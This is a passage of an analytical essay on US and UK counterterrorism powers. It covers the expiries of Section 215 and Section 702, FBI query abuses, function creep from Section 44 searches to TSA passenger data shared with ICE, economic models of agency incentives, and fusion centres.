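Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for a specific number. The order gave it records of that number's calls and of the calls of every number in contact with it. Congress allowed six months for the change, so the surveillance court let bulk collection resume at the end of June, after a gap of about four weeks, and continue until the end of November.

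In 2018 the NSA found that phone companies had been sending it records under the replacement programme that it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted all the records it had collected under the programme since 2015, and it closed the programme early in 2019. The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to look into a person and drop the matter, and the other led to an investigation.

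In August 2019, months after the NSA had turned the programme off, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, asked Congress to make the authority for it permanent. He argued that it might be useful again one day. An agency can say that about almost any power, which is a good reason to require the agency to justify the power at a fixed date.

Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, and House leaders withdrew theirs in May after President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The law went back to an older version that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms. But a saving clause preserved the broader power for investigations that began, and offences committed, before the expiry date.

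Officials still make considerable use of what remains. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) shows that the number of phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers in records obtained under business-records orders rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. That is more than one would expect from an expired power, though far below the hundreds of millions of call records the NSA used to receive each year.

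### How Section 702 works

Section 702 also grew out of a secret programme, begun in October 2001, under which the NSA intercepted international calls and emails without court approval. The *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary law authorising such surveillance, which it let lapse in February 2008 and replaced with Section 702 that July.

Under the original FISA, judges had to find probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702 they approve a set of rules, and officials then choose the targets themselves. ODNI describes the process in roughly these steps:

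1. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the surveillance court a certification. It names the kinds of intelligence they want, such as intelligence on terrorism or on foreign governments, and sets out rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results.
2. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Constitution. Its approval is good for up to a year.
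3. Analysts choose targets, who must be foreigners, must probably be abroad, and must be likely to have or receive intelligence of an approved kind. Analysts do not have to suspect them of a crime.
4. The government orders American phone, email and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
5. The messages go into databases, where analysts can look for an American by name, phone number or email address.

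Critics call the last step a backdoor search. An FBI agent needs a warrant to get an American's emails from the provider, but not to look for the same emails among messages the government has already collected.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

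These figures come from ODNI, and its FBI year runs from December to November. The FBI row counts distinct terms, so an agent who looks up the same address fifty times adds only one, while searches for one person with several phones and email accounts may add ten. The FBI also searches a much smaller store than the other agencies, because it receives the messages of only about 3% of targets. Arguably the most important number is how many Americans have messages in these databases, and there is no official estimate of it.

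### Misuse and the 2024 changes

The FBI searched far more often a few years ago, using nearly three million terms about Americans in 2021 and 119,383 in 2022. Many searches broke the rule that each must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, and quotes the surveillance court as calling the violations "persistent and widespread".

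Agents looked up people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020 and people they suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Brennan Center also lists searches for journalists, political commentators, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the search on the donors said foreigners might be trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify searching them.

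Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*. FBI staff must now write down a reason for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days. The renewal also banned nearly all searches that look only for evidence of a crime. But officials can now demand help from almost any business with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places like hotels and restaurants.

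ODNI attributes the low search numbers since then to tighter controls and caution among agents. But most of the drop came before the 2024 Act, after the FBI changed its own systems. Nobody outside the government can be sure of the current figures. The Brennan Center (2026) argued in testimony to Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all its searches. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports that the surveillance court recently found significant compliance problems. As of early December 2026, the government had not published the court's latest order, from March.

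### The warrant dispute

On 12 April 2024 the House voted on an amendment to require a warrant for searches aimed at Americans, with exceptions such as emergencies and consent. It failed because the vote was tied at 212 to 212. Both parties were split, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour.

Supporters of Section 702 first argue that the programme as a whole is valuable. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on material from the programme. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that intelligence officials told House Republicans the programme is often the main or only source in places where other methods would be very dangerous or costly.

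The oversight board, which had seen little value in the phone records, found in July 2014 that Section 702 was the starting point for uncovering previously unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases. One began with an email to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan, which led the FBI to Najibullah Zazi and his plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The 60% figure is less informative because it measures how often analysts use the material, on any subject, but not how often they need it.

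None of this counts directly against a warrant rule, which would not change the surveillance of foreigners. The intelligence from Zazi's email came from watching the foreign end of the conversation. Supporters make two further arguments for searches aimed at Americans. *Section 702*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the searches to an FBI agent looking at a suspect's tax returns, which the government already holds lawfully. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

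The practical argument is stronger. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told Congress in 2023 that a warrant requirement would amount to a de facto ban. Agents often search early to find out whether a name in a tip matters, and at that stage they rarely have enough evidence to get a warrant.

One federal district court has held that agents should have had a warrant for such searches, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The court still allowed the evidence. No court had reached that conclusion about warrants before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was on appeal in March 2026.

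Critics reply to the practical argument with the government's own numbers. FBI searches have fallen by 94% since 2022, and officials still describe the programme as indispensable. Of the 7,413 terms the FBI used in 2025, 3,934 concerned people who were already targets or subjects of an investigation, and agents would have evidence to show a judge in at least some of those cases. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person, such as a possible hacking victim, and the FBI could often ask that person for consent. That leaves roughly 2,700 terms, although the FBI's categories are good-faith estimates and omit some searches.

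The workload would be even smaller under some proposals. The Security and Freedom Enhancement Act, as Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee introduced it in 2024, would let agents run searches freely and require a court order only to read the messages they found.

Even so, the change would greatly increase the court's workload. Its traditional individual orders covered only about 606 targets in 2025, so even a thousand extra applications a year would be a large addition. The court would probably need more judges and staff, and agents would lose some early leads. These drawbacks look modest on the public evidence, since officials have described very few cases in which searching for an American's messages, rather than a foreigner's, made the difference. The government may have better examples that are still classified, but it has had more than a decade of renewal debates in which to declassify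 them.

### The 2026 expiry

The two-year renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders sought a five-year extension, then the 18-month one President Trump wanted, but both votes failed (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 17 April Congress settled for an extension to 30 April.

The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day both chambers agreed to another short extension, to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111.

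By early June, negotiators seemed close to a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant rule. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for accusing the president's opponents of mortgage fraud, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats, including strong supporters of Section 702, said they would not renew it while he was in line to run the spy agencies.

On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against extending Section 702 to 2 July. The extension needed a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure House leaders had chosen. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June, for the first time since Congress created it.

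Collection continued the next day because of a transition clause. Any order or directive issued before the expiry "shall continue in effect" until its own end date (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court had approved a new set of certifications on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

Some members of Congress worried that companies would stop cooperating. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, recalled that a couple of large firms had threatened to do so in 2024. But the law protects companies from lawsuits when they obey an existing directive, and a company that refuses can face fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). After the temporary law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo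 refused to obey a directive, and the surveillance court ordered it to comply.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could so easily avoid.

The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and supporters of Section 702 began pushing to have it renewed before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A defence bill carried a four-month extension of Section 702 in December 2023. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". *Establishment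 Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Warner also wants a renewal this year, while Wyden opposes renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms.

The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced on 12 November that 27 groups had signed a letter against using the defence bill to do so. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports no later decision and still describes the law as lapsed.

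### What the lapses ended

None of these lapses has shut down a working surveillance programme for more than about four weeks. The June 2015 lapse interrupted bulk collection of phone records until the court let it resume. The collection ended for good that November because Congress had banned it after a leak, a critical report and a defeat in court. By the time Section 215 expired in 2020, the NSA had given up the replacement programme because of errors and poor results. The expiry still mattered because it removed the NSA's legal basis for restarting the programme, an option Coats had wanted to keep.

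The 2026 lapse has so far amounted to a nine-month extension that Congress did not vote for. In earlier years, members who wanted a warrant rule risked blame for a gap in surveillance. This time Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, could tell colleagues that surveillance would "continue unchanged", as CBS News reported in *House rejects last-minute extension for key FISA spy power*. The transition clause therefore made the expiry date less effective at stopping surveillance, but made it easier for members to hold out for reform.

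If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the power will expire, with much more serious consequences. The government would generally need a court order, backed by probable cause, for each target of this kind of surveillance. It could not get orders for 350,000 people, and many of them would not meet the standard, so most of the collection from American companies would have to stop.

Officials might look for another legal basis. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could support more interception abroad, but it probably could not compel companies inside the United States to hand over messages, because FISA makes the procedures Congress has enacted the exclusive means for such surveillance.

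## Counterterrorism powers turned to other targets

Function creep is the use of a power against targets or for purposes other than those that justified it. It can happen with or without normalisation, which keeps a power in force for longer, and normalisation can also happen without function creep. For example, the American emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979 and still concerns Iran. Both happened in France, where the interior minister used emergency powers to put climate protesters under house arrest within weeks of the Paris attacks, and Parliament later made versions of those powers permanent.

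Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a little more of the same, and people may notice only later that the system has a different job. Koops also asks why critics call such a change "creep" when they could call it innovation. The word already contains an accusation, so it helps to separate the ways in which a power can spread:

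- New targets: the legal definition stays the same, but officials use the power on people who have little to do with terrorism.
- A wider definition: legislators or officials count more things as terrorism, and every power tied to that word then reaches more people.
- New users: another agency obtains data collected for counterterrorism and uses it for its own work.

### Searches without suspicion

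The use of section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 spread beyond counterterrorism, but the power was permanent from the start rather than a temporary measure that became normal. A senior police officer could authorise searches across an area for up to 28 days, subject to the Home Secretary's confirmation. Any uniformed constable there could then stop and search people without suspecting them of anything. The senior officer only had to consider the authorisation "expedient" for preventing terrorism, which means no more than "advantageous" or "helpful", according to the judgment excerpted in Police Human Rights Resources' *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom*.

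The Metropolitan Police authorised Section 44 searches throughout London and renewed the authorisation continuously from February 2001. Most Londoners did not know this until Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton sued. Police had searched them both on 9 September 2003 outside an arms fair in east London. Gillan was a student on his way to protest, and Quinton was a journalist who had come to film the demonstration. Two years later, police used Section 44 on Walter Wolfgang, an 82-year-old who had heckled the Foreign Secretary at the Labour Party conference and was trying to get back in.

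Police made 33,177 of these searches in 2004/5 and 117,278 in 2007/8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010). Much of the increase followed the failed car bombings in London in June 2007. The judges cited Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, who had found that none of the many thousands of searches had related to a terrorism offence. In 2009/10 police made another 101,248 searches, which led to about 500 arrests, none for terrorism.

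Police defended the searches as a deterrent, and arrest figures do not measure how many attackers were deterred. Carlile supported the power in principle but found that officers were stopping people who could not realistically be terrorists, in some cases apparently to balance the ethnic statistics.

In January 2010 the Strasbourg court ruled unanimously for Gillan and Quinton, holding that the power violated the right to private life because the law put too few limits on the police. It also warned that officers could misuse such a power against protesters. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, suspended searches of people without suspicion that July. Before authorising searches under the replacement power, a senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the searches necessary to prevent it. Police in Great Britain did not use the new power until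 September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train. That gap suggests that the police had not needed most of the earlier searches.

### Cartels, domestic politics and Palestine Action

On 20 February 2025 the US State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, among them the Sinaloa Cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. It also listed them under Executive Order 13224, President Bush's asset-freezing order of September 2001.

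Congress had not changed the definition of terrorism. The statute covers assassinations, some kidnappings, and the use of firearms and explosives to endanger people "other than for mere personal monetary gain". Cartels kill mostly to protect a business, so critics thought the label fit poorly. The government argued that these groups also murder officials and control territory, and that their drugs do more damage than most terrorists have. About 80,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2024.

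Designating cartels as terrorist organisations made it a crime to give them material support such as money, goods or services, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The statute has no express exception for people who pay under threat, which worries companies whose Mexican suppliers pay protection money. Designation does not authorise military force, but in September 2025 American forces began bombing boats that the administration said belonged to "narco-terrorists". By the end of the year, the strikes had killed more than 100 people.

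President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It orders the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, about 200 teams of federal agents and local police, to investigate networks behind political violence. Since 2001, federal law has defined domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to coerce the public or the government. But the memorandum's list of politically motivated terrorist acts includes trespass, civil disorder and organised doxing (publishing someone's private details), which often don't endanger anyone's life.

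NSPM-7 also names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads behind the violence. All three are lawful opinions. A presidential memorandum can determine whom investigators look at, although it cannot create a crime and American law has no procedure for banning a domestic group. People may lose a good deal of privacy in an investigation that never leads to a charge.

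British ministers can ban domestic groups, and in 2025 they banned Palestine Action. The group had damaged the property of companies it linked to Israel's military, above all the arms maker Elbit Systems. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military planes. The ban took effect on 5 July, making it a crime to belong to the group, invite support for it or display a sign that suggests support.

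Parliament widened the legal definition of terrorism in 2000 to include serious damage to property. Palestine Action's co-founder, Huda Ammori, did not dispute in the lower courts that the group was "concerned in terrorism" under that definition (Kosmin, 2026). Her lawyers argued that the ban was disproportionate because officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. Police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban, most of whom had held up placards, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

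The High Court found the ban unlawful in February 2026, but five Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision in June. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), they considered the group a covert organisation on an "escalating trajectory" and could not identify a milder measure that would have disrupted it as effectively. They also accepted that the ban would deter some people from lawful protest. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) adds that the judges thought it unusual to ban a group whose main aim was to damage property. The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved judgment, so the ban remains in force.

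The Court of Appeal gave the Home Secretary wide discretion in judging future risk. Verfassungsblog's *The Judiciary Exits the Scene* (2026) objects that this removes any meaningful legal limit on banning groups that have had very little to do with terrorism. That seems slightly too strong, since the judges did examine each alternative to a ban. But a broad definition of terrorism does much less harm when courts look closely at how ministers apply it, and the judgment makes such scrutiny less likely.

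### Watchlists and passenger data

The US government merged its terrorism watchlists in 2003. By 2017 the combined list held about 1.2 million people, some 4,600 of them American citizens or permanent residents. Officials can add someone on reasonable suspicion, without a hearing. A smaller No Fly List bars people from boarding planes. In 2019 the government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had shared the watchlist with more than 1,400 private entities, such as the police forces of private universities and hospitals.

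Checking travellers against the lists produces a much larger body of data. Airlines used to do this themselves, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) explains in *Secure Flight Program* (2008). TSA, which runs airport security, then took over the task, so every domestic passenger's name and birth date now goes to the government. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) states that the purpose is to make air travel secure and to support counterterrorism by detecting people on the watchlists, and it does not mention deportation.

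In May 2025 TSA signed an agreement to share passenger data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. According to Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026), TSA had supplied records on more than 31,000 travellers by February 2026. TSA's tips led to over 800 arrests, or about one for every 39 records. Reuters could not establish how many were made inside airports.

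The press revealed TSA's data sharing with ICE in December 2025. In January 2026, TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House committee under oath that "we don't send the information to ICE". The public saw the agreement only in July 2026, after the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) had sued for it, and the government had blacked out almost all of the pages that specify the data. ICE stores the data it receives in its own database. The agreement has no end date, though officials are to review it every five years, according to Government Executive's *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (2026).

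Some of the people ICE arrested had final deportation orders. Others had applications pending, including an Irish couple who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years. In a letter to the two agencies, Ramirez, Tlaib and other members of Congress (2026) also describe ICE officers in Atlanta handcuffing an American citizen. Rashida Tlaib introduced a bill in August to stop the sharing. Tubman (2026) reported in *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week* that airport arrests were still drawing protests in late November.

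### When voters approve

The passenger data agreement is easy to criticise because it was secret. The proposal to stop people on the terrorism watchlist from buying guns is a harder case for critics. New Jersey enacted such a ban by ordinary statute in 2013. Between 2004 and 2015, people on the list went through background checks for guns 2,477 times, and the sale was allowed to proceed in about 90% of cases. Congress debated a national ban after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. A CNN poll that month found 85% of Americans in favour, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

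One answer is that this would not be function creep, because Koops's definition requires the change to be imperceptible and legislators would have weighed the new use in public. Voters who disliked the result could have elected others to reverse it. Counting open amendments as creep would make the term cover most of what legislatures do.

The other answer is that the list's standard is too low for this use. Officials built the list to decide who gets extra questions at an airport or a border, and they set a low standard for adding names because a mistake would usually delay the traveller by an hour or two. (The No Fly List, which carries a heavier penalty, has a stricter standard.) Using the main list to take away a constitutional right makes each mistake more harmful without making mistakes rarer. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2016 proposals partly on these grounds, although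 it generally supports gun regulation. Majority support is also weak evidence that a burden is fair when hardly anyone in the majority expects to bear it.

The second answer is more convincing, unless the legislature also rebuilds the safeguards for the new use, such as requiring stronger evidence and a prompt hearing. A public vote does not guarantee that legislators will consider those safeguards. The House of Commons approved the ban on Palestine Action by a majority of 359, but the same order banned two violent far-right groups, and members could not amend it or vote on each group separately.

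### The argument from efficiency

Defenders of reuse argue that the government has already paid for the tool and already holds the data, so using it against another serious crime costs little and intrudes on hardly anyone new. It would be strange for one agency to know where a wanted person will be tomorrow morning and not tell another agency in the same department. Before September 2001, American intelligence officers and criminal investigators did keep relevant information from each other, with terrible results. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both TSA and ICE, did not answer Reuters' questions about the sharing, saying only that TSA was seeking to improve "resiliency, security, and efficiency". Medill on the Hill's *ICE data sharing concerns dominate Homeland Security Committee hearing* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican on the House committee, made the case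 on democratic grounds, saying that Americans had elected Trump to solve the immigration problem.

A critic has to show that the new use of these powers does too little good, or that it causes a harm the defender has left out. Pointing out that the purpose has changed is not enough, because the defender admits that and sees nothing wrong with it.

Section 44 fails on the first count. About 0.5% of its searches in 2009/10 ended in an arrest for any offence, compared with about 9% of ordinary searches, which required reasonable suspicion. Before the cartels were labelled terrorists, the Treasury could already freeze drug traffickers' assets under a 1999 law, and prosecutors could already seek life sentences for the leaders. The label mainly added the power to prosecute people who help a cartel in less direct ways, which also creates a risk for people who pay a cartel under threat.

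The case for sharing the airport data omits the damage to the bargain under which the government got it. Passengers must hand over their details to fly, and the government justified this requirement by the danger of terrorism. If officials can later use the data for anything important, the original limits meant little, and people have good reason to resist the next request, including one to monitor computers for rogue AI. Nobody has published good evidence that the sharing weakens aviation security, for example because airport staff stop cooperating or travellers give false names. A critic's better argument is that Congress never voted on the sharing. If 800 arrests justify it, the administration could have made that case openly and asked for a law.

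## Agencies with a stake in the threat

An agency has a stake in a threat when its budget, authority or standing depends on the threat continuing or seeming to continue. Agencies that ask to keep a counterterrorism power, or to use it for something new, usually know more about the threat than the people who decide on the request, and may lose staff or influence if it is refused.

The claim is that incentives tend to lead an agency with a stake in a threat to describe a larger threat, and ask for more power to deal with it, than an equally well-informed outsider with nothing to gain would. This does not imply that officials want attacks or lie about them, and most people who work in counterterrorism plainly want to prevent murder. They can be sincere in making their case, just as firefighters who hate fires may sincerely oppose closing their station.

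The economist Abigail Hall argues against the post-2001 security state in *Post-9/11 fear grew the surveillance state. 25 years later, it's still growing* (Reason, 2026). She describes taking a preschool child through an airport checkpoint, past a face scan, a body scanner and a man having his hands swabbed for explosives. The child will grow up thinking these checks are routine, although they are a direct response to the attacks of September 2001. The ratchet argument rests partly on this kind of habit, which explains why travellers stop objecting but not why the agency that runs the checkpoint so rarely proposes to remove anything.

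### Where the incentive comes from

The best-known explanation comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon. He argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a government bureau gains from a bigger budget, which brings staff, prestige and promotions. The legislature knows roughly what the bureau's service is worth but not what it costs to provide, so the bureau can offer its services as a single package for a fixed sum.

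Suppose that Q units of protection are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature, and that each unit costs c. The legislature would do best at Q = (a − c)/2b, where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. The bureau can insist on twice that amount, (a − c)/b, where the total value equals the total cost. A greater perceived threat raises a, because it makes protection seem more valuable.

Niskanen's assumption that bureaus want the largest possible budget is too simple. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover kept the bureau out of drug enforcement, which would have brought more agents and money but also a risk of corruption. Agencies often care more about their independence and reputation than their size.

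Reputation matters because officials expect much more blame for missing an attack than for investigating someone needlessly. If p is the chance that a suspect is dangerous, M the blame for a missed attack and N the blame for a needless investigation, a self-protective official investigates whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)N. If M is a thousand times N, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. Investigating at such low odds could be the right policy, since attacks are far worse than most investigations. But the incentive is distorted because many people never learn that the government has investigated them and so cannot complain, which makes N smaller than the real harm.

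However, blame does not always hurt the agency. The US intelligence services failed to stop the September 2001 attacks, yet by 2010 their announced budget was about two and a half times as large as before. An individual officer may dread missing an attack even if the agency receives more money afterwards.

Secrecy makes any of these biases harder to correct. Most of the evidence about the size of the threat is visible only to the agency, which also has considerable control over what gets declassified. For example, outsiders could not check the NSA's claim of 54 disrupted plots until people with security clearances reviewed the cases.

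Money also gives people outside government a stake. In a book cited by Reason (2012), the *Washington Post* reporters Dana Priest and William Arkin counted some 1,200 government organisations and more than 1,900 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009, Michael Chertoff publicly called for more body scanners. Chertoff had led the Department of Homeland Security until January 2009, and his consulting firm had a scanner manufacturer as a client. He had favoured scanners while in office, so the client probably did not change his mind, but companies can hire people who already agree with them.

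Grants can affect which sites local governments report as targets. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined a national database of possible terrorist targets, which officials used in dividing grants among the states. Indiana had 8,591 entries, about 50% more than New York, and one of them was a popcorn business with five employees. Vague instructions to the states may explain much of this, but the grants also gave states no reason to keep their lists short.

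### Dragu's model of an agency that always wants less privacy

An agency can be biased towards intrusion even if it does not care about its budget. In *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, Dragu (2011) models a contest between a terrorist organisation and an antiterrorist agency that wants to prevent attacks but also to limit its own effort.

- The terrorists choose a level of activity, a, and the agency chooses a level of effort, e. Neither sees the other's choice first.
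- The two choices together determine the probability of a successful attack, which rises with a and falls with e.
- The law fixes the level of privacy. Weaker privacy makes terrorist activity more expensive and the agency's effort cheaper.

Weaker privacy can make attacks more likely. If terrorists respond to it by becoming less active, each hour of the agency's work prevents less, and the agency may cut back by enough to outweigh the drop in terrorist activity.

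A simple version of Dragu's general model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Let the probability of an attack be a(1 − e), where a is the terrorists' activity and e is the agency's effort. The terrorists gain G from an attack, and their activity lowers their payoff by Ka²/2. The agency loses L = 100 from an attack, and its effort lowers its payoff by Ce²/2. The best replies are then a = (G/K)(1 − e) for the terrorists and e = (L/C)a for the agency. Suppose a new surveillance law doubles K for the terrorists and lowers C for the agency by 10%.

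| | Strong privacy | Weak privacy |
|---|---|---|
| G/K | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 25 | 22.5 |
| Terrorist activity, a | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Agency effort, e | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Probability of an attack | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Agency's expected loss from attacks | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Agency's cost of effort | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Agency's total loss | 12.0 | 10.2 |

The public now has less privacy and is less safe, yet the agency is better off because it saves more on effort than it loses from the extra attacks. With other numbers, attacks become rarer, as one would normally expect. Whatever the numbers, the agency gains from weaker privacy because it makes the agency's work easier and its opponent less active. Dragu concludes that the agency will always want less privacy, even where the reduction harms security.

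An agency's support for a surveillance power is poor evidence that the power works, because the agency would support it whether or not it worked. Lawmakers need other evidence, such as what agencies have found using a similar power. Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn drew that conclusion from a later model in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), and they put the burden of proof on officials who want discretionary powers. In their model, if explicit legal limits are in place, stronger electoral pressure to provide security always improves it.

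The 2011 model has several weaknesses as a description of real agencies. It gives the agency no reason of its own to value privacy, but real officials may have principles and may also fear lawsuits and leaks. When an agency saves effort, it can also save taxpayers money, so some of its gain may be a public gain. Agencies also did not visibly reduce their effort after 2001, when their powers and budgets grew together. These objections count more against the prediction that security will suffer than against the inference about evidence.

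### Bueno de Mesquita's model of visible security

Elected governments have a different problem. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. Some security measures, such as airport screening, are visible and protect against one kind of attack. Others, such as informants inside a terrorist group, are hidden and work against many kinds.

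The government divides its budget among visible security measures, hidden ones and other things it would like to fund. Voters can see what it spends on visible measures, but they cannot tell how the rest is divided. Terrorists then choose the kind of attack that offers them the most, given the defences. Voters who suspect that the government will neglect security reward visible measures, because those are the only ones they can observe. The government responds by spending more on visible measures than would be best for security.

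The waste is greatest when terrorists can easily switch targets, because guarding airliners then mostly moves attacks elsewhere. In 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found such an effect in data on the metal detectors airports had introduced twenty years earlier. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, nobody exaggerates the threat, and voters and the government both behave sensibly given what they can see. The model predicts too many checkpoints and guards and too little hidden intelligence work, while in Dragu's model the agency wants to look into more private lives. Bueno de Mesquita's model fits airport screening and Dragu's fits the NSA's phone-records programme, so neither explains the whole expansion after 2001.

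### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices where state and local police share information with each other and with federal agencies. States set up dozens of them with federal grants after 2001 so that clues local officers noticed would reach the people looking for terrorists. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the centres for two years and published its findings in October 2012. The subcommittee found that the programme had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

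Investigators read more than 600 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centres filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them because they were useless or might break the law. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, 94 had some connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot.

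The department could not work out how much it had spent. Security Magazine reports that government estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion. A centre in San Diego bought 55 flat-screen televisions for what it called open-source monitoring, which staff said meant watching the news. Another centre drafted a report on a Muslim group's list of recommended books.

The investigation supplies unusually direct evidence that officials knew things that Congress did not. *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an official who described some of the centres' intelligence as "a bunch of crap" while the department was publicly calling the centres a centrepiece of its counterterrorism strategy. Congress had held hearings and received thousands of pages of assessments without finding the worst problems. POGO complained that the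 Senate report had itself left out the centres' reliance on contractors.

Defenders had some good replies. The department called the report outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal analysts. Dansky (2012) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union that the subcommittee's own parent committee denounced the findings and credited the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. The investigators had examined little more than a year of federal reporting, and a phone call between two analysts who know each other might never appear in a report. Officials cited the foiled 2009 New York subway plot as a success, but an intercepted email had started that investigation, so a fusion centre can at most have helped later.

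The centres survived, and there are about 80 today. Most now deal with ordinary crime and natural disasters as well as terrorism. Governors may well find this broader work useful, but it also means that a centre no longer needs a terrorist threat to stay open.

### Informants and stings

In a sting, an undercover officer or paid informant gives a suspect the opportunity to commit a crime. The method suits terrorism cases because people could die if investigators waited for the suspect to act alone. It also allows the FBI to create a plot involving someone who might never have done anything, and then count foiling it as a success.

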